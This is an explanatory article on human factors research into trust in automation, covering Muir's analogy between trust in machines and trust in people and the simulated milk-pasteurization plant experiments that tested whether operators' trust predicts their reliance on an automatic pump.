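# Does trust in a machine predict its use? Muir's analogy with trust between people and the simulated plant experiments

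## Trust, reliance and the operator's choice between manual and automatic control

Research on trust in automation asks what leads people to trust a machine that does part of their work, and whether that trust determines how much they use it. It belongs to human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together. The topic took shape in the 1980s around power stations, chemical works and other plants where computers had taken over much of the minute-to-minute control. In 1987 Bonnie Muir proposed that people come to trust such machines much as they do one another, and that this trust determines whether they hand work over to the machines. She and Neville Moray later tested the idea on people running a simulated milk pasteurization plant.

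### Supervisory control

An operator in charge of a pump that moves milk from a storage vat to a heater can run it manually or automatically. In manual mode, she watches the level in the vat, types in a target flow rate, and adjusts the rate when the level drifts. In automatic mode, a controller matches the flow out of the vat to the flow coming in while she watches, and she can switch back to manual at any time.

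Engineers call the second arrangement supervisory control: a person sets goals for automatic controllers, watches them and steps in when needed. The name comes from an analogy with managing people, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) spelled out in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. A manager gives general directions, and the staff work out the details and report back in summary. The book records a two-day workshop of nine specialists, including Moray, in February 1983. It divides the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Its simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to stop the doors closing automatically. Nuclear plants are at the other end of the range. Their electronics trigger the emergency safeguards in an extreme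 abnormality, while people take the follow-up actions and deal with less threatening failures themselves.

Engineers of the time worried about what happens when the operator has to intervene. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers who automate a process still expect the operator to monitor it and take over when it fails, although manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one by the time the plant needs rescuing. Leaving the pump in automatic therefore lets the operator's skill fade, but running it by hand gives up the better control for which the owners presumably installed the controller.

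According to Sheridan and Hennessy's group, operators may step in too rarely because the system has always done well, or too often because it has failed before. Both explanations involve trust, but trust was one of several suspected causes from the start. The group also suggested that an operator may hold back because she cannot cope or forgets, and may interfere because she likes to be involved.

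The group still gave trust a special place. They thought that operators act on how trustworthy a machine seems to them, whatever its real trustworthiness. An operator who doubts that the controller will carry out a command spends time checking it, and past some point she will prefer to do the job herself and will be more efficient doing so, which means that even a sound controller can be useless to her. Sheridan and Hennessy suggested that measuring an operator's trust would help to predict performance, and they called for research towards a theory of trust in supervisory control. They had little evidence, and some of it suggested that distrust was not the main problem. In a 1982 study they cited, fairly novice operators chose a computer algorithm even though readily available evidence showed that they could do the task better and faster themselves.

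### An attitude and a behaviour

Because "trust" can describe what an operator thinks or what she does, researchers call the attitude trust and the behaviour reliance. The most common definition of trust comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which describes it as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance means leaving the task to the automation, which some authors call "use" or "dependence".

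Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, following a model by the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. In this model, beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

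Trust and reliance can therefore each occur without the other, so we can't reliably infer an operator's trust from whether she chooses manual or automatic control. She may think poorly of the pump controller but leave the pump in automatic because she is busy with an alarm on the heater. Her colleague may think the controller is excellent but run the pump by hand because he is even better at it or wants to stay in practice.

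In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators perform several simulated flight tasks at once, with automation available. The aviators' questionnaire ratings of trust did not predict how much they used the automation. But the heavier their workload, the more often they accepted a prompt to switch the automation on. With so few participants, a weak link between trust and use could have gone undetected, but the effect of workload was clear.

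Social pressure can also affect whether operators choose manual or automatic control. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the night shift ran the process manually unless management was present. A record of that plant's control mode would show more reliance on the controller when managers were there, but the operators' opinion of it probably did not change.

Some researchers do not separate trust from reliance. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, defined trust as a propensity to accept vulnerability and nevertheless use the automation, which he would measure by people's stated intentions or their actual behaviour. This definition fits ordinary speech, but if using the machine is part of what trust means, then "trust predicts use" is true partly by definition, and no experiment could count against it. Testing Muir's proposal is therefore worthwhile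 only if trust and reliance are measured separately.

### Too much and too little

Calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how well it performs. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the corresponding behaviours in 1997, using "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it or using it too little.

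Lee and See give two examples of misuse. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and then ran aground. As an example of disuse, they cite some paper mills that lost much of the benefit of their automatic controllers because operators rejected them.

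Overtrust and misuse probably go together much of the time, as do distrust and disuse, but they are separate problems. The operator busy with an alarm may misuse a bad controller without overtrusting it. How much reliance is too much also depends on the alternative to the machine. If the controller holds the right flow 90% of the time, an expert who manages 95% by hand has good reason to switch it off, while a novice who manages 70% has good reason to leave it on. Both may have judged the controller perfectly, in which case their trust needs no correction.

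### How researchers measure the two

Most studies measure trust by asking participants how much they trust the machine. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the milk plant experiment with the questions that Muir and Moray had used. After every run, participants rated how much they trusted the pump by marking a 100-millimetre line from "not at all" on the left to "extremely high" on the right. The position of the mark gave a score from 0 to 100. They answered other questions in the same way, including whether they could predict the pump's behaviour from moment to moment and whether they could count on it to do its job.

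Such ratings are direct and easy to collect, but they are coarse. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, object that a scale reduces a many-sided attitude to one value, and that occasional ratings miss changes in between. Ratings are also hard to compare between people, because a 70 from someone who rates everything high may express less trust than a 60 from someone who seldom gives high ratings. Comparing a person's ratings with their own earlier ones largely avoids this problem.

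Researchers can measure reliance by recording behaviour, without a questionnaire. In Lee's experiment, the measure was the share of time that the operator kept the pump in automatic mode. Ranes and colleagues also measured the time with the automation engaged, and counted separately how often the aviators switched it on unprompted and in response to a prompt. Because behaviour is much easier to record than an attitude, some researchers use it as their measure of trust. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, criticises this practice because it assumes a perfect correlation between trust and reliance, which are only loosely connected.

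### Correlation, between people and within one person

A correlation coefficient, *r*, is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two measures follow a straight line when plotted against each other. At +1 every point lies on a rising line, at −1 every point lies on a falling line, and at 0 a straight line does not help predict one measure from the other. The square of *r* is the variance explained, which is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. "Explained" does not imply causation here. In Lee's first milk plant experiment, the correlation between trust in the pump and time in automatic mode was 0.31. The square of 0.31 is about 0.10, so differences in trust accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in reliance.

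The figure of 0.31 is hard to interpret. It rests on 324 pairs of numbers, 36 from each of nine operators. Three operators ran the pump only by hand and three only in automatic, so the reliance of these six never changed and could not rise or fall with their trust. The 0.31 therefore mixes differences among all nine operators with changes over time in only three. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (2017), a guide to data of this kind, calls it improper to treat repeated observations of the same people as independent.

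The mixture matters because the between-person and within-person correlations can have opposite signs. *Disentangling within- and between-subject correlations in cognitive models* (2026) uses the psychologist Ellen Hamaker's example of typing. People who type faster than others make fewer mistakes, because they are better typists, but any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster. Speed and mistakes are therefore negatively correlated between people and positively correlated within a person.

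An invented example shows how the same thing could happen with the pump. Three operators each work with two versions of the controller, which deliver the requested flow 80 and 95 per cent of the time. Arun is highly skilled at manual control, Beth has two other machines to mind, and Carl is suspicious of automation in general. Trust is a rating from 0 to 100, and reliance is the share of time spent in automatic control.

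| Operator | Trust, 80% controller | Reliance, 80% controller | Trust, 95% controller | Reliance, 95% controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arun | 60 | 20% | 80 | 40% |
| Beth | 40 | 60% | 60 | 80% |
| Carl | 20 | 40% | 40 | 60% |

Each row shows one operator with both controllers. With the better controller, every operator's trust is 20 points higher and reliance is 20 percentage points higher, so the within-person correlation is +1. Each column compares the three operators using the same controller, and the between-person correlation is −0.5 in both columns. Arun trusts the controller most and uses it least, while Beth uses it most with only middling trust. A researcher who pooled all six pairs of numbers would get a correlation of −0.09 and might report that trust has almost nothing to do with reliance, even though the two rise together for each operator.

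The relevant correlation depends on the purpose. A manager who wants to identify likely over-users with a trust questionnaire needs a strong between-person correlation, and in this example would pick the wrong operator. A designer who hopes that operators will use a controller more as they come to trust it more is interested in changes within a person. But even a within-person correlation of +1 would not show that trust increased use. Trust and reliance were both higher with the better controller, and the operators might have used it more simply because it left them less to correct, without their trust having any effect.

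### Three claims in one proposal

Muir's proposal contains three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others:

1. Trust in a machine has the same parts as trust in a person, such as the expectation that the other can do the job and the expectation that it will carry out the duty it was given.
2. Trust in a machine falls after a failure, and recovers afterwards, in the way that trust in a person does.
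3. Trust in a machine predicts reliance on it.

Trust could predict use even if Muir's analogy with trust between people is wrong, and the analogy could be right even if trust doesn't predict use. In the first case, an operator might trust a pump for quite different reasons than she trusts a colleague, but still leave it in automatic exactly when she trusts it. In the second, her trust might have all the parts of trust between people, and collapse and recover in the same way, while her workload and skill determined whether she chose manual or automatic control. The prediction also combines two claims, that people who trust the pump more use it more, and that a person uses the pump more when she trusts it more. The second can be true when the first is false, as with Arun and Beth.

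## How Muir carried trust between people over to machines, 1983 to 1994

When Sheridan and Hennessy called for a theory of trust in supervisory control, social scientists already had theories of trust between people, and Muir borrowed two of them. The sociologist Bernard Barber had described what people expect of those they trust, and the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna had described how trust grows within couples. Muir first applied these ideas to machines in a 1987 paper on decision aids, which are computer systems that advise an operator what to do. In 1994 she published a longer theoretical paper with a table that combined the two accounts.

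### What people expect of those they trust

Barber complained in *The Logic and Limits of Trust* (1983) that people used the word "trust" vaguely and with many meanings. He defined it as a set of expectations of three kinds. Persistence is the expectation that the natural and moral order will continue, so that the heavens will not fall and other people will mostly be decent. Competence is the expectation that someone can do the job, as when a patient trusts a surgeon to operate well. Fiduciary responsibility is the expectation that people will carry out their duties to others, and put others' interests before their own when duty requires it. People expect this particularly of those who hold power or special knowledge, such as parents, officials and doctors.

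A person can be competent without being responsible, and the reverse is also true. A skilled surgeon may recommend operations that his patients don't need, because he earns a fee for each one. His colleague may be honest but have shaky hands. A patient has good reason to avoid both, but more training would help only the colleague.

Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, include a literature review by Jeffrey Brasher that describes how Muir applied Barber's definition of trust to automation. She preferred it to other definitions she had found because it recognised that trust has several dimensions. Persistence matters because operators can predict what the plant will do next only if physical laws stay constant. Competence is closest to what people usually mean by trusting a machine, since engineers build automation to perform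 a task and operators expect it to work. Responsibility matters because the system may have information, authority or power that the operator lacks. For instance, an operator who can't see the milk in the pipe depends on the gauge to know how fast the milk is flowing.

Lee explains that Muir further divided competence using the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Roughly, these mean carrying out a practised routine, following a known procedure, and reasoning about a situation that no procedure covers. An operator might trust the pump controller to hold a steady flow and slow down when the vat runs low, but not to deal with a blockage that the controller's designers never considered.

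### How trust grows between partners

Psychologists had mostly treated trust as a characteristic that a person brings to dealings with others in general, as Rempel recalls in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*. In *Trust in Close Relationships* (1985), he, Holmes and Zanna argued that the trust between two partners belongs to their particular relationship. They gave it three bases:

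- Predictability is confidence in the partner's specific acts, from having seen them repeated.
- Dependability is confidence in the partner's character, such as honesty or reliability.
- Faith is confidence that the partner will be caring in situations that the couple has never faced.

Rempel, Holmes and Zanna thought that trust develops from predictability to dependability to faith as a relationship matures. Suppose a man always phones his wife when he is going to be late. She comes to expect the call, which is predictability. After a while she concludes that he is considerate, which is dependability. Eventually she develops faith, which goes beyond her evidence. She feels sure that he would stand by her through a serious illness, although neither of them has ever had one.

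They tested the theory with a questionnaire. According to PsyToolkit, a website for running psychological surveys, the sample was 30 married couples, five couples who lived together and 12 who were dating exclusively. On average, the men were 31 years old, the women were 29 and the relationships had lasted 9.1 years. Participants rated statements about their partners on a seven-point scale. One statement about predictability was that the partner behaved very consistently. One about dependability was that the partner kept promises, and one about faith was that the partner would be concerned for the participant's welfare when the couple faced an important decision of a kind new to them.

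*The Development of Trust in Romantic Relationships* (Campbell and Camanto, 2025) describes how the researchers reduced 26 statements to 17 using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements whose ratings tend to rise and fall together. Five of the remaining statements measured predictability, five dependability and seven faith. The researchers had written one statement, about feeling uncomfortable when the partner makes important decisions, to measure dependability, but they moved it to predictability because it correlated better with the statements there.

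Faith correlated most strongly with love and happiness. It was also the only basis with a distinct link to the belief that the partner's motives were intrinsic (roughly, that the partner valued the relationship for its own sake). The average scores were 5.2 for predictability and 5.8 for both dependability and faith, so the sample probably included few couples with little trust. Predictability scored lowest, which is slightly awkward for a theory that treats it as the foundation, although scores from different sets of statements are hard to compare.

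The study began as Rempel's undergraduate thesis, and Rempel now calls it "seriously under-powered" by today's standards and its results preliminary. The division into three bases has held up reasonably well. Campbell and Camanto recently gave the original 26 statements to a much larger sample and found the same three groups, with a slightly different selection of statements. But Muir also borrowed the order in which the bases were said to develop, which nobody had observed in couples. A survey that questions established couples once can't show which basis came first, and Brasher noted in a 1995 review that research on how trust develops had produced only correlations.

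### Muir's table

Muir's table has Barber's expectations in the rows and the three bases in the columns. The rows for competence and responsibility are roughly as follows, where "the other" can be a person or a machine.

| Expectation | Predictability of acts | Dependability of dispositions | Faith in motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | The other behaves predictably | The other has a dependable nature | The other will go on being dependable |
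| Responsibility | The other consistently behaves responsibly | The other has a responsible nature | The other will go on being responsible |

The first example is trust in the milk pump's competence. If an operator asks for a certain flow rate twenty times and gets it every time, she finds the pump predictable and expects to get that rate again. When she stops thinking about single requests and decides that it is a good pump, she is judging its dependability. In Muir's version, this judgement concerns the whole machine rather than any one component. She has faith in its competence if she expects it to cope with a flow rate higher than any she has tried, or to work as well next year.

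The predictability entry is odd if taken literally. A pump that always delivers a tenth less than the operator requests is perfectly predictable, and she can compensate by requesting more. She would presumably still prefer an accurate pump, so competence includes delivering the right flow as well as a consistent one.

In the responsibility row, the pump's duty is to keep the heater supplied and report the flow correctly. The gauge agrees with the level in the vat whenever the operator checks, so she expects it to agree next time. Later she concludes that the pump reports correctly whether or not anyone checks. Finally, she trusts it to report a failure during an emergency unlike any she has seen.

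For a machine, this row is hard to separate from competence. A surgeon who is able to do his duty may choose not to, but a pump that can deliver the flow does so when it receives the command. Raeth and Reising met this difficulty when they applied the scheme to a computer that takes over some of a fighter pilot's work. They described responsibility as willingness to perform a task, in contrast to ability, and then asked that the computer carry out the tasks that the pilot or an agreed plan had given it. A computer that failed to do so would seem broken rather than unwilling. The row is easier to separate from competence in the case of the gauge, because a pump could move the milk perfectly while misreporting how much it moved.

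Muir was not consistent about whether machines have motives. The last column of her table is headed "faith in motives", but its entries for competence and responsibility cover only what the other party will do in future. She likewise defined faith in a machine as an expectation about how it will perform in situations beyond the evidence so far. In the persistence row, however, the entries on the moral order describe both humans and computers as acting decently and being good by nature.

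### What the scheme predicts

The scheme leads to several predictions about an operator with an unfamiliar pump:

- Her trust will depend first on its predictability, then on its dependability and finally on faith.
- Her trust will depend more on the pump's competence than on its responsibility.
- Erratic flow will lower her trust. So will a false gauge reading, even if the flow is right, because the pump has then failed in responsibility.
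- Her trust will fall sharply if the pump lets her down after she has come to trust it, and will be slow to return.
- She will leave the pump in automatic if she trusts it and intervene if she doesn't.

*Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ingram, 2023) reports Muir's warning that distrust is particularly hard to overcome when a trusted system fails at its task. A study of 82 couples that Holmes and Rempel published in 1989 suggests why. A third of the couples first recalled an occasion when the partner had been responsive, a third recalled a disappointment, and a third recalled neither. The couples then discussed a difficult issue in their relationship, watched a recording of the discussion, and rated the moments that had affected them. Low-trust couples rated their partners' behaviour most negatively, whatever they had recalled. If operators are similar,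 one who has lost trust in the pump will give it little credit when it works well.

The same study fits the prediction of a sharp fall in trust less well. High-trust couples reacted most positively of all after recalling a disappointment, apparently because they saw it as a small part of a good relationship. This suggests that strong trust can sometimes protect a relationship from bad news. It doesn't refute the prediction, because recalling an old disappointment is much milder than suffering a new betrayal.

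### Advice to designers

Muir wanted people's trust in a machine to match its performance, which sometimes means lowering that trust. Ingram lists four recommendations from Muir's 1987 paper. A decision aid that advises the milk plant's operator when to change the flow rate can illustrate them.

Designers should help the operator see how trustworthy the aid is by training her in how it works and displaying the reasons for its advice. They should also tell her how reliable it is and where its limits lie, so that she can judge it by a realistic standard. An operator who expects perfect advice may discard a good aid after its first mistake. Designers should give her more authority than the aid over which of them does each task, so that she can act on her judgement of it. If her trust is too high or too low, they should find out why and correct that cause. For example, more practice at overriding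 the aid will not help if she distrusts it because she wrongly thinks it ignores the temperature of the milk.

In 1994 Muir added that managers should introduce new systems carefully and keep early errors to a minimum, before distrust can form. This is in tension with the rest of Muir's advice, because an operator who sees only flawless performance in her first weeks may come to expect it always, and Muir wanted designers to correct such unrealistic standards. A careful introduction would probably have to include some failures and explain each one.

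All of this advice would make just as much sense to an operator who thought of the aid as a complicated measuring instrument rather than a colleague.

### Can a machine betray anyone?

The main conceptual objection to Muir's analogy is that machines have no motives. Lee and See call this a fundamental challenge because loyalty, benevolence and shared values, which are central to trust between people, all involve intentions. They add that trust between people is reciprocal. A man who knows that his wife trusts him may behave well partly to keep her trust, but the milk pump works the same whether or not the operator trusts it.

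Philosophers have made a similar point by separating trust from reliance, a word they use more broadly than human factors researchers do, for counting on something to happen. Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that to trust people is to depend on their goodwill, which is why they can betray us as well as disappoint us. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, his neighbours would have been disappointed but not let down, because they were counting on his habits, not his goodwill. Richard Holton added in 1994 that trusting someone includes being ready to feel betrayed if they fail us. When a car breaks down, we may be angry, but we don't feel betrayed.

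On this view, an operator can only rely on a pump. The pump may fail, and its gauge may be wrong, but it cannot betray her. If the philosophers are right, "sharp loss after a betrayal" cannot apply to a pump, although an operator's trust might still fall sharply after a fault.

Evidence from couples gives the objection some empirical support. In 2004 Paul Miller and Rempel reported on couples they had followed for two years. The best predictor of whether trust rose or fell was whether people credited their partners with good motives, even when they felt their partners had behaved badly. How the conflicts had turned out mattered less. If people update their trust in each other largely by interpreting motives, that process may have no counterpart when an operator watches a pump.

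### Two replies

One reply is that the designer's purpose takes the place of a motive. Lee and See, following Rasmussen and colleagues, say that automation embodies its designers' intentions. The controller matches the flow into the vat because an engineer wanted it to, and an operator who knows this has a reason to expect the controller to serve her goals.

This reply gives the operator someone to trust, but the trust is no longer quite in the pump. Ingram cites several researchers who argue that trust in a machine is partly trust in the company behind it, and that a machine reflects the abilities and biases of its designers. The operator sees the same wrong number whether the manufacturer knowingly sold a pump with a false gauge or the gauge wore out, but the manufacturer has betrayed the buyer only in the first case. The reply therefore works better for trust in a product before use than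 for the changes in trust that follow a particular fault.

The other reply is that only the operator's attitude matters for predicting what she does. She may feel betrayed by a pump and switch it off, whether or not a pump can really betray her. Lee and See point out that people attribute intentions to machines, especially sophisticated ones with human characteristics such as speech. A milk pump with a numerical display does little to encourage this. Experiments are needed to find out whether people react to its failures as they would to a person's.

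Rempel's definition of trust is broad enough for Muir to apply to machines. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna defined trust as an expectation about future events, held with some degree of confidence, and Rempel now says that almost anything can be its object, including computers and artificial intelligence. This answers the complaint that it makes no sense to speak of trusting a machine, but it also makes the analogy much less informative. If trust is confidence in a forecast, then trust in a husband and trust in a pump have that much in common by definition, and so does trust in the weather. For intimate partners, Rempel and Holmes used a narrower definition that does not fit a pump, because it involves people expecting their partners to care for them and respond to their needs.

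### How much of the analogy the predictions need

Some of the predictions would be true of anyone who learns from experience, even without an opinion of the machine's character. An operator who only counts how often the pump delivers the right flow will expect less of it after several failures and will have more reason to take over.

Raeth and Reising built a computer model in which a pilot judges an automated aid by averaging its past performance. When every past moment counted equally, a severe fault lowered the average from 95 to 90, and it did not recover in the period they plotted. When recent moments counted much more, the average fell from 95 to 76 and recovered only to 80 by the end. These are calculations rather than measurements of real pilots, but they show that averaging alone can produce a steep fall and a slow, partial recovery. An operator who switches to manual after a fault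 also stops seeing the controller work, so she gets no new evidence that could raise her opinion of it.

The prediction about betrayal depends on the stronger analogy only if trust falls further than the fault justifies. A single fault can reveal a serious defect, so a large drop in trust can be sensible. If an operator reacted more strongly to a false gauge reading than to an equally harmful error in the flow, that would be better evidence of something like betrayal. She might still have a practical reason, though, because she uses the gauge to detect other faults.

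The order of the three bases depends most on the analogy with trust between people. Partners have to work out each other's character from what they see, but an operator has usually been trained and told what the pump is for before she runs it. Lee and See note that trust in automation can begin with faith when operators have read a description of its purpose, as it did in Muir and Moray's experiment. They suggest treating the bases as levels of abstraction, from particular acts up to general purposes, and say people need not reach them in a fixed order.

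The order may not hold for couples either. Campbell and Camanto compared 387 people in relationships of less than six months with 460 people in relationships of more than five years. Trust was about equally high in both groups, and if anything slightly higher in the new relationships. The same was true of predictability, dependability and faith, and the statements people rated clustered into the same three sets in both groups. The researchers did not follow anyone over time, and they caution that experience may still change trust in ways the scores don't show. But couples who lose trust in each other presumably tend to separate, which should have raised average trust in the older relationships, and it was still no higher than in the new ones.

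## The milk plant experiments of Muir and Moray, 1989 to 1996

To test Muir's predictions, she and Moray needed a machine they could make more or less accurate, both in how it worked and in what it reported, and operators who were free to use it or not. They used a computer simulation of a milk pasteurization plant. Muir described two experiments in her 1989 thesis, and she and Moray published them in 1996 as *Trust in automation. Part II*, the companion to the theoretical paper that contains Muir's table. John Lee and Moray had already published a follow-up in 1992.

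Moray, Hiskes and colleagues wrote in *Trust and Human Intervention in Automated Systems* that many authors thought a person and a computer together did better than either alone, but that there was little quantitative modelling of what makes people take over from machines. With the simulated milk plant, Muir and Moray could record an operator's trust separately from the operator's choice of manual or automatic control, and then compare the two.

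### How the plant worked

Lee later reprogrammed the plant in order to repeat the first experiment, and describes its workings in detail. Raw milk flows through a pipe into the main vat. A pump moves it from the vat to a heater, where steam warms it. After the heater, a three-way valve sends the milk to one of three places, depending on its temperature:

- Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius is properly pasteurized and goes to the output vat.
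- Milk above 85 degrees has burnt and goes to a waste vat.
- Milk below 70 degrees goes back to the main vat, and the plant heats it again.

The operator has to produce as much pasteurized milk as possible. The score is the amount of pasteurized milk divided by the amount that has left the main vat. If the pump moves 100 litres, and 90 reach the output vat, six come back cold and four burn, the score is 90%. The operator also has to keep about 500 litres in the main vat, because the plant shuts down if the vat runs dry.

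The operator can set a target himself or leave it to an automatic controller only for the pump. The valve always works automatically. He always runs the heater by hand, setting both the flow and the temperature of the steam, so he still has plenty to do when the pump is in automatic.

### Nine versions of the pump

The six operators in the first experiment were male engineering students. Lee describes them as graduate students with experience of process control or thermodynamics, so they probably understood heaters and flow rates better than most people. The experimenters offered them a bonus and trained them for at least seven sessions, until their average score reached 80%, so they were skilled at running a plant that worked properly by the time the faults began.

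Muir and Moray then varied how accurately the pump delivered the requested flow (its control) and how accurately it reported the flow delivered (its display). Each could be correct, wrong by a constant proportion, or wrong by an amount that varied at random. The combinations gave nine versions of the plant. Every operator ran each version four times, for 36 runs per operator and 216 in total.

The table shows what happens in each version after a request for 20 litres a second. The error sizes come from Lee's version of the experiment, where a constant error makes the value 10% too high and a variable error scatters it around the correct value with a standard deviation of 2%. Lee had limited information about the original plant's settings, so Muir's operators may have faced larger or smaller errors.

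| Flow delivered (litres a second) | Honest display | Constant display error | Variable display error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact control: 20 | 20 | 22 | About 20 |
| Constant control error: 22 | 22 | 24.2 | About 22 |
| Variable control error: about 20 | The true rate | 10% above the true rate | Close to the true rate |

When the two constant errors occur together, the display reads 21% above the requested rate. If the request is 20 litres a second, the pump delivers 22, and the display adds 10% to that and shows 24.2.

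An operator who watches only the display can't tell some of these faults apart. If he asks for 20 litres a second and reads 22, the pump may be delivering too much, or it may be delivering the right amount while the display is wrong. He has to look at the vat to find out which. Suppose milk is flowing in at 20 litres a second and none is coming back from the valve. If the pump is delivering 22, the vat loses two litres a second, and 500 litres will be gone in just over four minutes. If only the display is wrong, the level stays where it is.

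Both faults also complicate the heating. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that milk arrives at 5 degrees and the operator sets the steam to bring 20 litres a second to 77 degrees. If the pump delivers 22, the same heat warms a tenth more milk, which reaches only about 70.5 degrees. If the pump delivers 20 but the display reads 22, and the operator sets the steam for 22, the milk reaches about 84 degrees. The valve would accept the milk in both cases, but only just. A fault of this size could therefore give the operator a good reason to trust the pump less without harming the plant's output.

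After every run, the operators rated the pump on the 100-millimetre lines described earlier. Lee reproduces the questions, which cover each part of Muir's theory. For competence, the operators rated how far the pump performed its function properly and produced the requested flow. For responsibility, they rated how far it performed the task it was designed for and maintained the volume in the system. For faith, they rated how well they expected it to cope with other states of the system in future. They also answered separate questions about their trust in the pump's response, their trust in its display and their overall trust in the pump.

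The second experiment also used engineering graduate students. Muir and Moray's published summary reports the findings of the two experiments together. The figures below for scores and time in automatic mode come from the experiment with six operators.

### What lowered the operators' trust

Both kinds of fault lowered trust in the pump. Operators trusted it most when its control was exact, less when it had a constant control error and least when the error was variable. Trust followed the same order for display errors, so an inaccurate display reduced trust in the pump as a whole, as Muir had predicted.

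The variable errors ranked low even though they may well have been smaller than the constant ones. With Lee's settings, a constant control error always adds two litres a second to a request for 20. With a variable error, the flow is within 0.4 litres a second of the request about two-thirds of the time. But an operator who has noticed the constant error can compensate by asking for about 18.2 litres a second to get 20. He can't correct for a random error in advance, because he doesn't know whether the next one will be too high or too low.

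Changes in trust over the four runs fit this explanation. According to Lee, trust in the original experiment tended to grow over the runs when the pump was exact or had a constant error, but not when the error was variable. The operators may have been learning how the first two kinds of pump behaved. These changes must generally have been small, since *Trust in automation. Part II* reports that trust changed very little with experience, apart from a few notable exceptions. This doesn't mean that trust is fixed from the start, because the operators had already had at least seven training sessions and may have formed most of their opinions about the pump by then.

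Muir and Moray also found that any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. The operators' average score was 97.3%, so less than 3% of the milk that left the main vat failed to reach the output vat. Despite this high score, low trust in the pump could be well calibrated, because the score measures the operator and the pump together. If a pump delivers 10% too much and its operator corrects for it, the plant does well because of the operator, who is right to think the pump is inaccurate.

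The result is still useful to designers. An engineer who tests only a plant's output may leave a small gauge error uncorrected because it seems harmless, but the operators will notice the error and may trust the pump less.

### How far distrust spread

*Trust in automation. Part II* reports that distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component. It did not spread to an independent automatic component in the same plant or to other plants.

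The pump both delivered milk and reported how much it delivered, so an operator who found the display wrong might also doubt that the pump was delivering milk properly. The independent component was presumably the three-way valve. Lee notes that the original experiment found no significant effect on the valve, and so asked the later participants only about the pump.

People make similar judgements about each other. A patient who learns that his surgeon lied about a fee may begin to doubt the surgeon's skill, but he has no new reason to doubt the anaesthetist. The result fits Muir's analogy and the view of Rempel and colleagues that trust belongs to a particular relationship. But a much simpler explanation fits equally well. Two functions of one pump may share parts, so a fault in one is some evidence of a fault in the other, whereas the valve has its own sensor and function.

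Distrust could also have seemed to spread because the operators did not know which function was at fault. An operator who asks for 20 and reads 22 may lower both ratings until he has checked the vat. Muir and Moray said that their operators could detect the errors and tell control problems from display problems, which probably limits how much of the original result this explains. But the operators needed time to do this, and they first rated each plant after a single run.

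The finding that distrust did not spread to the valve is weaker evidence than its spread within the pump, because an experiment with six operators can easily miss a moderate effect. Distrust did not carry over from one plant to the next, however, which is reassuring for the design. Each operator ran nine plants in succession, and if a bad pump had lowered his trust in all the later ones, his ratings would have depended heavily on the order of the plants.

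### Competence and responsibility

Muir had predicted that trust in a machine would depend more on competence than on responsibility, and the results supported this. *Trust in automation. Part II* reports that the operators based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

Muir and Moray reached this result by regression, a method that finds the best straight-line prediction of one measure from one or more others. They tried to predict overall trust from the competence ratings, the responsibility ratings, and both together. Stepwise regression starts with the measure that predicts best and adds another only if it improves the prediction enough.

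The method gives unreliable results when the predictors are highly correlated with each other. Lee reports that Muir and Moray recognised this problem, and concluded that competence and responsibility both contributed significantly to trust and were highly correlated. Suppose, with invented figures, that competence correlates at 0.85 with trust, responsibility at 0.83 with trust, and the two at 0.90 with each other. Competence alone explains 72% of the variation in trust, responsibility alone explains 69%, and both together explain 74%. The method selects competence first, and responsibility then adds only 2 percentage points. If a few operators had marked their lines slightly differently, the order might have been reversed.

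The questions also overlap, because a pump that delivers the requested flow will generally do what it was designed to do and maintain the volume in the system. The operators were choosing between two descriptions of a working pump, one of the pump by itself and the other of its place in the plant. We can't learn much from their answers about whether people expect anything like a sense of duty from machines.

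The experiment supports the more limited conclusion that operators judged the pump mostly by how well it did its job. That is compatible with Muir's analogy, since people judge surgeons by competence too, but someone who thought of the pump purely as a tool would have made the same prediction.

### Faith before predictability

The three bases of trust appeared in the reverse of the order Muir had borrowed from Rempel and colleagues. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes the original finding as trust that evolves from faith to dependability to predictability.

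Muir and Moray used regressions to find which rating best predicted overall trust at three points. The best predictor was faith in the first training session, dependability in the last training session, and predictability in the last run with the plant that had no faults.

A natural explanation is that after one session, an operator has seen too little of the pump to know whether it is consistent. He may therefore use a general impression of how good it is both to say how much he trusts it and to guess how it will cope in future. After many sessions, he has seen the pump respond to hundreds of requests and can base his trust on that. If so, trust develops in nearly the reverse of the order Rempel described for couples.

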